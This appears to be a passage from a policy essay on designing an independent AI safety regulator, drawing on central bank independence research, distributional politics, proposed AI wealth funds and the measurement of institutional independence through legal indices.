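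Tests provide far more data than accidents because staff can repeat them thousands of times. Suppose a regulator will license a model only if a known jailbreak works in fewer than 1% of attempts. Testers try it 400 times and it works twice, a rate of 0.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.8%, so the model hasn't clearly passed. If they try 4,000 times and it works 20 times, the interval narrows to roughly 0.3% to 0.8%, and the model has clearly passed.

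If the regulator published the number of attempts in a test and the confidence interval for the result, outsiders could see whether it had passed a model on too little evidence. The regulator would still have to argue that the test measures a real danger. It should keep a jailbreak method secret while the jailbreak still works, which prevents most outsiders from repeating the test. A second laboratory with security clearance could repeat it, and the regulator could publish both results.

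Incident reports can also reveal more than the accident record if they include near misses. If bad oversight doubled the number of near misses from 20 a year to 40, a single year's count would usually distinguish it from good oversight. But the count also goes up when developers report more honestly. A regulator can withhold details that would help attackers and still publish the date, type and severity of each incident, which the public needs to see the trend.

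An outside auditor with clearance could read secret evidence and publish a verdict on whether it met the regulator's standard. The public would have to trust the auditor without seeing the evidence, so the auditor would need to be independent of both the regulator and the developers.

Legislative hearings are better at revealing how officials made a decision than whether it was right. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick the questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what technical evidence he had, whether other public models had the same capability and what would persuade him to lift the order.

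At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he insisted that it was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's AI center. The hearing therefore revealed something about the procedure but not the evidence behind the order. House members might have learned more in a closed session, but they couldn't have told voters what they learned.

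### Overriding a regulator in public

A government that has delegated a decision may still want to take it back in an emergency. An override is a legal procedure for doing so openly. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy by order if the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require it. The Treasury must put the order before Parliament, and it lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. New Zealand's 1989 act let the government give its central bank a goal other than price stability for up to 12 months, also by a public order.

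The political economist Susanne Lohmann argues that a well-designed institution combines credibility with flexibility. In her 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker like Rogoff's but can still overrule the banker if it accepts a loss for doing so. In ordinary times, that loss outweighs the benefit of overruling. After an extreme shock, the benefit would be greater than the loss, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

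In the licensing example, the government gained 2 by waiving the rule for an ordinary unsafe model. It would gain 22 by approving the exceptionally useful model whose safeguards had failed, but a strict regulator would block that model. If the government would lose support equivalent to 10 by openly overriding the regulator, it would do so only for the exceptional model. If it could get the same result with a private phone call and lose only 1, it would interfere in both cases. The option of an open override therefore does little good unless the law also makes private pressure difficult.

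A developer that expected its model to be worth 30 might also skip the safeguards and count on an override. The law could reserve overrides for developers that had followed the rules in good faith. That would help, but a government might still find it hard to refuse an exception if the model was valuable enough.

Open interference can do less damage to credibility than hidden interference because people know which decision it affected. Suppose politicians change one of a regulator's ten decisions. If they do it openly, people can still rely on the other nine, but if they do it secretly and the public later learns that one decision wasn't genuine, all ten become suspect. Lohmann observes that some breaches undermine an institution's credibility while others "do not register". People seem more likely to forgive a rare override under a publicly known procedure than a secret instruction.

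A regulator's independence depends on overrides staying rare. In 2022, the British Treasury wanted the power to make financial regulators write, change or withdraw rules on matters of significant public interest. According to Skinner's *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, the Bank of England's head of supervision objected that ministers could then override regulators just because they saw an issue differently. The government dropped the plan. Publicity may not deter overrides, because a president whose supporters disliked AI regulation might gain support by overriding a regulator.

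### Supervisors' judgement or published rules

A regulator can hold developers to published rules, or it can give its staff wide access and let them use their judgement. Large banks get a good deal of the second approach, known as supervision. Supervisors can read internal documents, question managers and press a bank to change practices that worry them, even if the bank hasn't broken a specific rule. In 2014, the Fed had teams of 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight most important American banking groups.

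*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should give officials this much discretion only where no other approach would work and the goal matters more than the risk of misuse, and that frontier AI meets this standard. There is a good case for that, because models change faster than rules do. A developer that knows exactly what a test contains can also prepare for it without making its model any safer, which is harder to do when supervisors may ask about anything.

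Skinner, a legal scholar, accepts independence for monetary policy but not for bank supervision. Economists outside the Fed can follow the models it uses to set interest rates, but no law defines what makes a bank "safe and sound", and supervisors don't have to present evidence for their conclusions. Some senators call the supervisors' judgements "secret lore". Skinner also argues that since 2008 the Fed's supervision has followed each president's agenda, from systemic risk under Obama to lighter regulation under Trump and climate risk under Biden.

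Some of this has more innocent explanations: any supervisor would have paid more attention to systemic risk after 2008, and presidents nominate the Fed official who leads supervision. But the mandate was so vague that the Fed could change direction without clearly breaking a promise, and for-cause protection can't prevent that.

Discretion is most useful when officials are looking for problems, but it damages a regulator's credibility most when they are deciding how to respond. A regulator could let its supervisors look wherever they liked, but block or recall a model only under a published standard and with written reasons. It would also need an emergency power for dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the standard.

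Rasser proposes a new agency that could begin a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency met its deadlines. Independent experts would check the evidence, and the agency would have to issue a written finding within 30 days. It would produce public and classified assessments. For a narrow jailbreak, it might require only a repair and monitoring.

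Under that timetable, Anthropic's models might still have gone offline in June. The controls lasted only 18 days, so the models could also have returned before the written finding was due. But the agency would have had to examine Amazon's report before acting and publish a finding that other developers could use to judge their own models.

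## Prior agreement on who gains and who loses

Published reasons may convince a developer that a regulator treated it fairly, but the developer still loses money when the regulator blocks its model. People who lose from a regulator's decisions can press politicians to abolish it, cut its budget or rewrite its mandate. Some political economists therefore think independence lasts only where a country has already settled the main conflict over who gains and who loses. A distributional agreement is a broadly accepted settlement of that conflict, including who gets compensation.

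### When a losing group will fight

Suppose a safety rule is worth 10 to most of the country but costs one group 4. If the group can get the rule overturned by spending 2 on lobbying, lawsuits and campaign donations, it will do so, because spending 2 saves it 4.

Now suppose the government pays the group 3 in compensation. The group then loses only 1 from the rule, less than the 2 it would have to spend to avoid that loss, so the rule survives. Everyone else pays the 3 and still gains 7.

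The payment has to stop if the rule ends. If the group could overturn the rule and keep the payment of 3, it would still save 4 by spending 2. The group also has to believe that the payments will continue, or it will fight the rule at the start. Once the group has stopped fighting and adapted to the rule, the government will be tempted to spend the money on something else, which is the time inconsistency problem again.

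Legal protection, like compensation, can keep a rule in place, because it raises the cost of overturning the rule. If that cost were 5 instead of 2, the rule would survive without compensation. But since *Slaughter*, Congress can give an American regulator less of this protection, so the rule's survival depends more on how much the losers lose.

A regulator can't pay the compensation because it has no power to tax one group and give the money to another. It can only offer the losers a weaker rule, and in the example it would have to give up more than half of the rule to bring their loss below 2. So the legislature has to settle the compensation, preferably before the regulator starts work. If the legislature leaves the question open, groups that want a better deal will try to get one by attacking the regulator.

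### Who protects a central bank

Adam Posen, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applied this kind of reasoning to central banks. In the theory of time inconsistency, a believable promise of low inflation benefits society as a whole. In *Declarations Are Not Enough*, Posen (1995) pointed to evidence that countries with more independent central banks lost more jobs when they brought inflation down. If low inflation hurts some people, making the central bank independent by law won't stop them from opposing it. An earlier version of the paper, from 1993, was subtitled "There is no Institutional Fix for Politics".

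Posen thought the bank needed a powerful group to protect it, and that this was usually the financial sector. Inflation tends to hurt banks, and governments listen to them on monetary policy. To estimate how effectively each country's financial sector could oppose inflation, he built an index from four facts:

- whether banks could work in at least two of securities, insurance and commercial lending, which would give the sector more of a common interest
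- whether someone other than the central bank supervised the banks, so that they had less reason to quarrel with it
- whether the country was a federal state, which he thought gave nationally organised lobbies more influence
- how likely two randomly chosen legislators were to belong to different parties, which counted against the sector because a national lobby does better when it has only a few party leaders to persuade

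Posen compared 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989. A country that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had, on average, 0.10 more legal independence on a scale from 0 to 1, and inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once he controlled for the index, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. He found a similar but weaker pattern in a sample that added 15 developing countries. He concluded that low inflation requires both an independent central bank and a coalition committed to protecting it.

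The index describes banking law and political structure, so it is only an indirect measure of what bankers lobbied for. West Germany was a federal state with low inflation, but its voters' bitter memories of hyperinflation may also have kept inflation low. In the rich countries, separate bank supervision clearly predicted lower inflation but not greater independence, which fits poorly with the theory that bankers lower inflation by protecting the central bank.

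Posen's account of Brazil shows the risk of relying on one group. The financial sector there had a reason to oppose low inflation, because banks had invested heavily in coping with hyperinflation and made large profits from it. Their profits fell when Brazil introduced a new currency in 1994.

Britain doesn't fit the story about bankers very well either, because a Labour government made the Bank of England independent. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, suggests in *Unelected Power* (2018) that the Conservatives were content to leave interest rates to politicians because they expected Labour to handle them badly and lose office as a result. Labour could avoid that risk by giving up control of rates. On this account, a party may create an independent body to help itself win elections, but the arrangement lasts only if it brings general benefits.

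How much people lose from low inflation also depends on how they settle wages. The political scientists Peter Hall and Robert Franzese compared rich countries from 1955 to 1990 in *Mixed Signals* (1998). Large unions and employers' associations coordinated their wage bargaining in countries such as Germany. They could see that a big pay rise would lead the central bank to raise interest rates, so they often held back. Where many small unions and firms bargained separately, no single bargain was large enough to affect the bank's decision, so nobody had much reason to hold back. Hall and Franzese found that central bank independence came with higher unemployment mainly in countries without coordinated bargaining. The German central bank benefited from an arrangement between workers and employers that it could not have created.

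### Fighting over who pays

People can agree that a policy must change and still spend years fighting over who will pay for it. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, used this to explain why governments let debt and inflation grow long after everyone could see they had to stop. They compared the opposing groups to two animals fighting over a prize until one gives up. Each group suffers while the crisis continues, but the first to give in pays more than half of the new taxes, and neither knows how long the other can hold out.

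A group will keep waiting for as long as

cost of waiting another month < chance that the other side gives in that month × gain if it does

Suppose the new taxes total 100, and the group that gives in first pays 70 while the other pays 30. Outlasting the other side saves a group 40. If another month of crisis costs a group 1, it will wait as long as it sees at least a 2.5% chance that the other side will concede during that month. If the split is 90 to 10, outlasting the other side saves 80, and a 1.25% chance is enough. A more uneven settlement therefore takes longer to reach.

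After the First World War, politicians in France, Germany and Italy agreed that their governments had to reduce large deficits. The left wanted to tax wealth and high incomes, while the right preferred taxes on consumption and a flat rate on income. France finally stabilised its finances in 1926 with a plan much like one that had failed in 1924. In both France and Italy, stabilisation came after the right had consolidated its power, and workers bore most of the cost.

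Alesina and Drazen chose these cases to motivate their model, so the cases can't also serve as a test of it. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, a later study of many countries, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) found that governments were more likely to stabilise their finances during a crisis or soon after taking office.

The Italian case shows that a conflict can end with one side's defeat instead of a bargain that both accept. Mussolini's government could impose the cost on workers because they could no longer resist. In a democracy, the losers get another chance at the next election, so a settlement that depends on one party's majority may not protect a regulator for long.

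### When losers find another way

A group that can't overturn a reform may still get what it wants by other means. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) models a lobby that pays a politician for a harmful policy, such as cheap credit that causes inflation. The politician gives weight w to citizens' welfare and 1 − w to the lobby's money. Each unit of the policy harms citizens by c, and a reform such as central bank independence adds a cost of r to the politician. The lobby has to pay (wc + r)/(1 − w) per unit to get the politician to agree.

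If the first unit is worth g to the lobby and each further unit is worth less, in a simple version the lobby will buy

g − (wc + r)/(1 − w)

units, or none if that figure is negative. The table uses g = 4 and c = 3, and the reform raises r from 0 to 1.

| Politician's weight on citizens | Harmful policy before reform | Harmful policy after reform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

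The reform helps most when a politician cares moderately about citizens. One who cares nothing for them will still sell most of the harmful policy, and one who cares a lot wouldn't have sold it even without the reform.

To check this prediction, Acemoglu and colleagues compared inflation before and after central bank reforms in 52 countries between 1972 and 2005. They grouped the countries by how tightly law and politics constrained the government. Among the 40 countries that introduced a reform, those with moderate constraints saw annual inflation fall by about 24 percentage points at the sample's average inflation rate. Hyperinflations had pulled that average up to 58%, and at the median rate the fall was about 11 points. Reform made no clear difference in countries with strong constraints. The results for countries with weak constraints were mixed, and in many estimates the researchers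 couldn't rule out that the effect was the same as in the middle group.

They also found signs that politicians who could no longer use inflation turned to government spending instead, which they call the seesaw effect. One estimate for the middle group was that spending rose by about 1% of GDP at first and 5% in the long run. Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991. When President Ernesto Samper later faced accusations that a drug cartel had funded his campaign, he couldn't buy support with cheap central bank credit, as an earlier president had done, so he spent heavily on public employees' wages and the army.

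These results are correlations. Countries often introduced central bank reforms together with other measures against inflation, and the finding on spending wasn't always robust. But the Colombian case suggests what an AI developer might try if it couldn't weaken a safety regulator. It could lobby Congress for protection from lawsuits, or ask the Pentagon to support a national security exemption. Politicians who created the regulator without settling what developers would get in return might end up deciding that piece by piece in other laws.

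### The taxes behind monetary policy

Even a central bank that controls interest rates depends on an agreement about taxes and spending. Suppose a government's debt equals one year's GDP, it pays 5% interest, and the economy grows by 3% a year before adjusting for inflation. To keep the debt from growing faster than the economy, the government needs a surplus of about 2% of GDP before interest payments. If the central bank raises rates by 2 points to fight inflation and the government eventually pays the higher rate on all its debt, the surplus it needs rises to about 4% of GDP.

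Stopping the growth of government debt requires someone to pay more tax or receive less from the government. If politicians can't agree on who, the debt keeps growing until lenders lose confidence or the central bank buys the debt with newly created money, which raises inflation. Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace set out this problem in 1981. The central bank can lose control of inflation even if it keeps all its legal protection.

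In September 2022, a British government budget set off a fire sale of government bonds, and the Bank of England had to buy some. OMFIF's *Building the bridge between authorities* uses the episode to argue that the separation between central banks and finance ministries was always weaker than it looked. It proposes that the two institutions agree in advance, and in public, on how they will cooperate in a crisis and when the cooperation will end.

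The British Treasury protects the Bank of England from losses on its large bond-buying programme. Because elected politicians had decided who would bear any losses, the Bank could buy bonds without making that choice itself. A law on AI could similarly state who pays when a regulator recalls a model that hospitals or banks depend on. Without such a law, officials deciding on a recall would know that they were also deciding which hospitals would face a large bill.

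### What unelected officials shouldn't decide

In his book, Tucker proposes the principle that an independent agency should be given power only if society's preferences about its purpose are broadly settled, politicians have trouble committing to that purpose, and the agency won't have to make big choices about distribution or values. He gives tax and social security as examples of decisions that should stay with politicians. He also wants public debate to come before delegation.

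His reason is that voters can remove politicians whose choices they dislike, but not the officials of an independent agency. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker adds that nearly every part of government has trouble keeping promises, so if that were enough to justify delegation, independent agencies could end up running almost everything. He doesn't think expertise is enough either, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians.

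The word "big" matters because almost any decision costs somebody money. When a central bank raises interest rates, borrowers lose and savers gain, but the legislature accepted those effects when it set the bank's goal. The bank shouldn't raise rates out of a belief that savers deserve more. Similarly, an AI regulator could decide whether a model exceeds a risk limit the legislature has set, but it shouldn't decide how much extra risk the country should accept to save a thousand jobs.

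*Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* objects that monetary policy now has large effects on distribution, so taking the principle literally would mean ending central bank independence. It considers ending independence as undesirable as leaving those effects unchecked. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* is more sympathetic to Tucker and would put tighter limits on the central bank tools that affect distribution most. Such limits seem more workable than a ban, since nobody can foresee every effect of a new tool.

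Money and Banking also discusses the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Tucker thinks Congress gave too much independence. The bureau had secure funding and a single powerful director, but these legal protections didn't resolve the parties' strong disagreement about its work and purpose. After the 2016 election, President Trump's budget director took over as acting director, and the bureau's policies changed sharply.

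### Who could lose from AI safety rules

People often confuse the conflict over who pays for safety rules with the conflict over who benefits from AI at all. A worker who loses a job to a perfectly safe model has a grievance of the second kind, which a safety regulator cannot address within its mandate. But if workers have nowhere else to take that grievance, they have good reason to press the regulator to block the model on some pretext.

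The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public would not trust a body that examined only the dangers that worry companies and security agencies and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. That is probably right, but adding those subjects to the regulator's mandate would force it to make exactly the choices that Tucker would leave to politicians. A separate jobs policy that voters could see working would protect the regulator better.

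| Group | What strict safety rules could cost it | What might make the rules acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers and their investors | Safeguards, delays and blocked models | Stable standards and deadlines for decisions |
| New AI companies | Fixed testing costs that large rivals can afford more easily | Free public testing, or exemptions for less capable models |
| Open-weight developers | Possibly the right to release their models at all | Strict rules only for models that pass a danger threshold |
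| Workers | Slower access to useful tools, with no protection from job losses | Income support or a share of AI profits |
| Regions with data centers | Construction work and tax revenue, if AI grows more slowly | Temporary help if projects stop |
| Countries without frontier developers | Sudden loss of access to foreign models | Notice, guaranteed access and a say in the standards |

Cash is the wrong compensation for some of these groups. Few voters would want to pay frontier developers for obeying the law, and those developers mostly need confidence that a model meeting the standard will pass. Fixed costs matter more to a new company. If a set of tests costs $50 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of it on testing, while one with $100 million spends half. Free testing would remove most of that difference.

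Open-weight developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy, and the developers can't take those copies back. If every licence required a developer to be able to withdraw its model, open release would become illegal. Some of these developers also believe that powerful AI should be open to everyone, and no payment would change their minds. Applying the requirement only to models above a danger threshold would reduce the conflict but not settle it, because the most capable open models would be the most likely to cross the threshold.

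In regions with data centers, some people depend on the construction work or the tax revenue, while others worry about electricity bills and would welcome a slowdown. November's exit poll showed how much the issue matters to voters, but not which settlement they would accept.

In June, the American order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats dependence on foreign computing power and models as part of the distribution problem. Foreign governments can't repeal an American law, but they can refuse to recognise an American regulator's decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies to be reluctant to accept standards from an industry-funded American body.

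The agreement doesn't have to satisfy every group. In the opening example, the rule was in danger only because one group's loss was greater than the cost of overturning it. Frontier developers could use their money to try to overturn a rule, and workers could use their votes.

### Proposals to share AI's gains

Politicians and companies proposed several ways of sharing AI's profits in 2026. The largest came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill in June that would make the biggest AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. The Next Web (2026) reports that he expected the fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay each American about $1,000 a year. The figures are consistent, since a 5% dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people.

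Two months earlier, OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund that AI companies would help start and that would pay money to Americans, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*. *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (Bajaj, 2026) describes Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the energy that data centers use and others' suggestions to tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process.

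Some of these ideas would help workers more than others. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compared several policies in an economic model and found that a token tax was the least effective at reducing inequality. In the model, AI software becomes so abundant that its share of the economy's income shrinks, and a tax on it therefore misses most of the gains.

Compensation may also have to grow. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises the incomes of those it complements. Total output rises, so a tax on the winners could leave everyone better off, but the tax rate has to rise as AI becomes more productive. A fixed payment would gradually become inadequate. If the losing group in the opening example lost 6 instead of 4 while its compensation stayed at 3, its net loss would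 be 3, which is again more than the 2 it would take to fight.

Shares solve this problem because their value rises with AI profits, but they create another. If the public owned $7 trillion of AI stock and a regulator's decision cut its value by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and the annual payment would fall by about $100 a person. Everyone in the country would then have a small reason to want dangerous models approved. The government would also get seats on the companies' boards, according to The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, so it would help run the companies it regulates.

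Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require the fund's commissioners to promote both public safety and financial solvency, but those goals could conflict if a valuable model failed a safety test. A fund that owned shares across the economy would be less exposed to a decision about one developer. OpenAI's proposed fund comes closer to this because it would also invest in companies that use AI, according to OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains*.

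The Sanders bill, too, would create losers with a strong motive to fight it. Existing shareholders would lose half of their stake, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the bill also covers data centers, AI services and advanced robotics. Shareholders could spend a great deal to defeat the bill and still lose less than if it passed.

Sanders and OpenAI both want a public fund, but they disagree widely on how much the companies should put into it. In July, the investor Scott Stanford wrote in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* that the plans were like shots on goal with nobody scoring. The politics look a lot like the stalemate Alesina and Drazen described.

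### Could the regulator come first?

Agreement sometimes comes only after an institution has succeeded. Britain's Conservatives opposed the Bank of England's independence in 1997 and accepted it within three years. Tucker himself counts the test of time as a source of legitimacy. People may come to support an AI regulator after seeing it make sensible decisions, even if they could never have agreed on its design.

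This is less likely to work for an AI regulator than it was for the Bank, because the regulator's successes are harder to see than low inflation. It would probably have to win support through visible things, such as fair procedures and quick decisions. Posen gives a less encouraging British example from 1990, when the government tied the pound to the German mark, hoping that the commitment would force the economy to adapt. The economy didn't adapt enough, and Britain had to abandon the link less than two years later.

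Another reply is that a country can agree on preventing catastrophes without agreeing on anything else about AI. Tucker notes that nobody seriously calls for more financial crises, whereas opinion on environmental policy is badly divided. Similarly, few people want AI to help terrorists build a biological weapon. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

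That is a good argument for a narrow mandate, but some conflict would remain. People who agree that a catastrophe would be terrible may still disagree about how much to spend, and how much delay to accept, to make one less likely. The June order dealt only with national security, yet it took useful tools away from security specialists and foreign customers. A survey question about slower development also doesn't ask people whether they would give up a particular job or medicine.

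Waiting for agreement is also risky. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of a serious accident is 2% under good oversight and 4% under bad oversight. Suppose a country can either create a regulator now without an agreement, or spend five years reaching an agreement and then create a regulator that lasts. If the early regulator fails, it fails after two years, and the country cannot try again within the decade.

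| Choice | Chance of a serious accident within ten years |
|---|---|
| Regulator now, and it lasts | 18% |
| Regulator after five years of negotiation | 26% |
| Regulator now, but politicians abolish it after two years | 31% |

On these invented numbers, creating the regulator now is the better choice if it has more than about a 36% chance of lasting. If the country could try again soon after a failure, a lower chance would be enough. A legislature could improve the regulator's chance of lasting without settling every argument about AI. It could start with the few dangers that nearly everyone wants to prevent, and make a deal beforehand with the groups most able to bring the regulator down.

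## How independence is measured

To test whether independence makes a public body more credible, researchers first have to compare how independent different bodies are. Most use an index, which turns the text of a law into a number. Economists built the first indices for central banks, and political scientists later adapted them to regulators. Independence has no natural unit, so each index depends heavily on its designer's view of which parts of a law matter.

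### Turning a law into a number

The designer picks some legal features, such as how long the head of the body serves, and scores each from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). The index is then a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a score, each w is the weight on that feature, and the weights add up to 1.

In 1991, the economists Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini measured the independence of central banks in 18 rich countries by checking the laws governing them against 15 criteria. Eight criteria covered political independence, such as whether the governor serves for more than five years and whether the government has to approve monetary policy. The other seven covered economic independence, and most of them concerned how easily the government could borrow from the bank. Each criterion was worth one point, except that a bank with no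 role in supervising other banks got two, so the maximum was 16. The United States, Switzerland and West Germany scored 13, while New Zealand and Portugal scored 3. According to *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (Adrian, Khan and Menand, 2024), the three economists called any way of combining the features "unavoidably arbitrary" and simply added up the points.

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored central banks in 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 features in four groups. A governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term 0.5 and a term under four years 0. A bank scores 0.83 on dismissal if the government can dismiss the governor only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if it can do so unconditionally. Limits on lending to the government count for 50% of the total,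 rules on the governor for 20%, and control over policy and the bank's objectives for 15% each.

The same bank can score quite differently on the two indices. The Federal Reserve scored 13 out of 16 on one, the same as West Germany's central bank, but on the 1992 index it scored 0.48 for the 1980s, well below West Germany's 0.69.

The heavy weight on lending makes some sense, because a government that can make the central bank lend it newly created money can cause inflation whatever the governor thinks. But it leads to odd results. Adrian and colleagues point out that a bank that has no say over monetary policy and cannot lend to the government scores higher on those two subjects than a bank that controls monetary policy and can make strictly limited loans to the government.

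They also object to partial credit. Suppose a central bank's board appoints the governor for ten years and the law bars the governor from other government jobs, but the government can dismiss the governor at will. This bank still gets 0.15 of the 0.20 points available for the governor's position on the 1992 index. Justice Sotomayor made the same point about the FTC in her *Slaughter* dissent.

Adrian and colleagues' own index therefore has ten yes-or-no questions, several of which require a bank to meet a whole list of conditions. The governor counts as independent only if all of these hold:

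- the term is longer than the electoral cycle
- someone outside the executive branch has a part in the appointment
- the government can dismiss the governor only for cause
- the job is paid
- the governor can't hold another senior executive post

A bank that meets four of the five gets nothing.

The weights are based on a survey that asked officials at 193 monetary authorities to rate the importance of each feature from 0 to 5, and 87 replied. This is less arbitrary than having researchers choose the weights, but it made little difference. Average ratings ran from about 4.1 for a ban on short-term lending to the government to 4.7 for financial independence, so weights in proportion to them would all fall between 9.5% and 11%, close to a simple average. The respondents also had a stake in the answer, since central bankers are unlikely to call their own protections unimportant. Response rates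 varied by region, with banks replying in 80% of European countries but only 17% of African ones.

Adrian and colleagues scored 151 central bank laws, mostly as they stood in 2020 or 2021. Of these, 58% let the bank set monetary policy without the executive's involvement. Only 25% met the standard for protecting the governor, and 17% met it for protecting the board. Many governments had apparently let their central banks set monetary policy without much protection for the officials who set it.

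Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, instead included as much as possible, with 42 criteria in 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. The criteria fall into six groups: the governor and board, monetary policy, objectives, lending to the government, finances, and reporting. Each group counts equally, which Romelli explains in *Notes on the Central Bank Independence* as a conservative choice, so a question counts for less in a larger group. The only question on objectives makes up a sixth of the index, while the bank's right to approve its own budget is one of 12 questions on finances and counts for about 1.4%.

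Designers of independence indices don't always agree on whether a feature increases or reduces independence. Romelli gives a central bank more points if it has to report regularly, reasoning that an accountable bank is harder for the executive to capture. Adrian and colleagues answer that Congress imposed reporting duties on the Fed in the late 1970s to make it less independent of Congress. Romelli also deducts points if the central bank supervises other banks. Adrian and colleagues leave supervision out because its effect varies so much between countries.

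### Has independence increased?

The average score on Romelli's index rose from 0.44 in the 1950s to 0.67 in 2018–23. Romelli counts 370 reforms over the century, of which 279 increased independence and 91 reduced it. Reform slowed between 2010 and 2015, but from 2016, 35 reforms increased independence and only seven reduced it. Romelli concludes that the slowdown after the financial crisis was temporary.

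In *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, Garriga (2025) applies the 1992 scoring rules to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and is less sure that the world is moving in one direction. The world average score has stayed between 0.58 and 0.60 since 2010, and 42 of the 174 reforms since 2000 (24%) reduced independence. Countries such as Venezuela and Belarus cut it substantially. Protection for governors hasn't improved on average since 2000, and in Latin America it has weakened.

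The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because both datasets record far more increases in independence than reductions. Romelli also calculated scores using the 1992 rules and got an average of 0.68 for 2018–23. Garriga's average is lower mostly because it includes countries that other researchers had left out, often authoritarian ones whose laws are hard to find and whose central banks have less autonomy.

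A single reform can also change the average a lot. In 2010, a reform raised the independence score of the Central Bank of West African States from 0.36 to 0.81. Several low-income countries share that bank, so the average for low-income countries rose almost to the level of rich ones. Because the average counts each country separately, this one reform looks like a broad trend.

The datasets differ even on what the laws contain. Garriga's and Romelli's scores on the same 1992 scale have a correlation of 0.75, so one set accounts for only a little over half of the variation in the other. The two researchers sometimes found different reforms, dated the same reform differently or read a clause differently. *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) also reports striking differences between legal indices for some central banks, even though most of the indices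 descend from the 1992 one. A gap of a few hundredths between two countries' scores is therefore very weak evidence that their central banks differ in legal independence.

| Index | Coverage | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini | 18 countries, 1989 | 15 | One point each, or two for no role in bank supervision |
| Cukierman and colleagues | 72 countries, 1950–89 | 16 | Half on limits to government borrowing |
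| Romelli | 155 countries, 1923–2023 | 42 | Six groups, weighted equally |
| Garriga | 192 countries, 1970–2023 | The 16 from 1992 | As in 1992, with an equally weighted version |
| Adrian and colleagues | 151 central bank laws, mostly 2020–21 | 10 | Survey of central bankers |

### Measuring independence in practice

All of these indices measure formal independence. Someone who scored the FTC from its founding law would still record that commissioners can be removed only for cause, because the text of that law didn't change when the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. They would have to read the court's decisions too, and even those wouldn't show how the commissioners and the White House deal with each other day to day.

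Cukierman and colleagues knew about this problem, so they looked for signs of actual independence. The simplest is turnover, or how many times a year a central bank changes its governor. In Argentina, the legal term was four years, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. From 1950 to 1989, the bank changed governors 0.93 times a year, so the average governor served about 13 months. Iceland's rate was 0.03. Across all countries in the study, the length of the legal term explained very little of the turnover.

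Cukierman and colleagues thought that independence probably starts to suffer when turnover of central bank governors exceeds 0.2 to 0.25 a year, because governors then serve for less time than a typical government. They were more cautious about treating low turnover as a sign of independence, since a governor who always does what the government wants may keep the job for decades. High turnover can also be misleading. Adrian and colleagues mention countries where governors step down voluntarily some time after a new government takes office, and ask whether this is better or worse than official dismissals for reasons unrelated to policy.

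Cukierman and colleagues also sent monetary policy specialists a questionnaire about what happened in practice. They got usable answers for 23 countries. The table compares some of those answers with the legal index and the turnover rate for the 1980s.

| Country | Legal index | Changes of governor per year | Specialists' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Costa Rica | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
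| Italy | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Peru | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Ethiopia | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Ethiopia's law gave its central bank more independence than Italy's did, and its governor stayed about as long as Britain's, but the specialists ranked it last of the 23 countries. Turnover and the questionnaire also gave different results for Costa Rica, which came second in the questionnaire although its governors lasted only two and a half years on average. Over the whole sample, the legal index was almost unrelated to turnover. It was weakly related to the specialists' scores, and only in industrial countries. The specialists worked at central banks, so they knew the subject well but may have rated their own banks too generously or too harshly.

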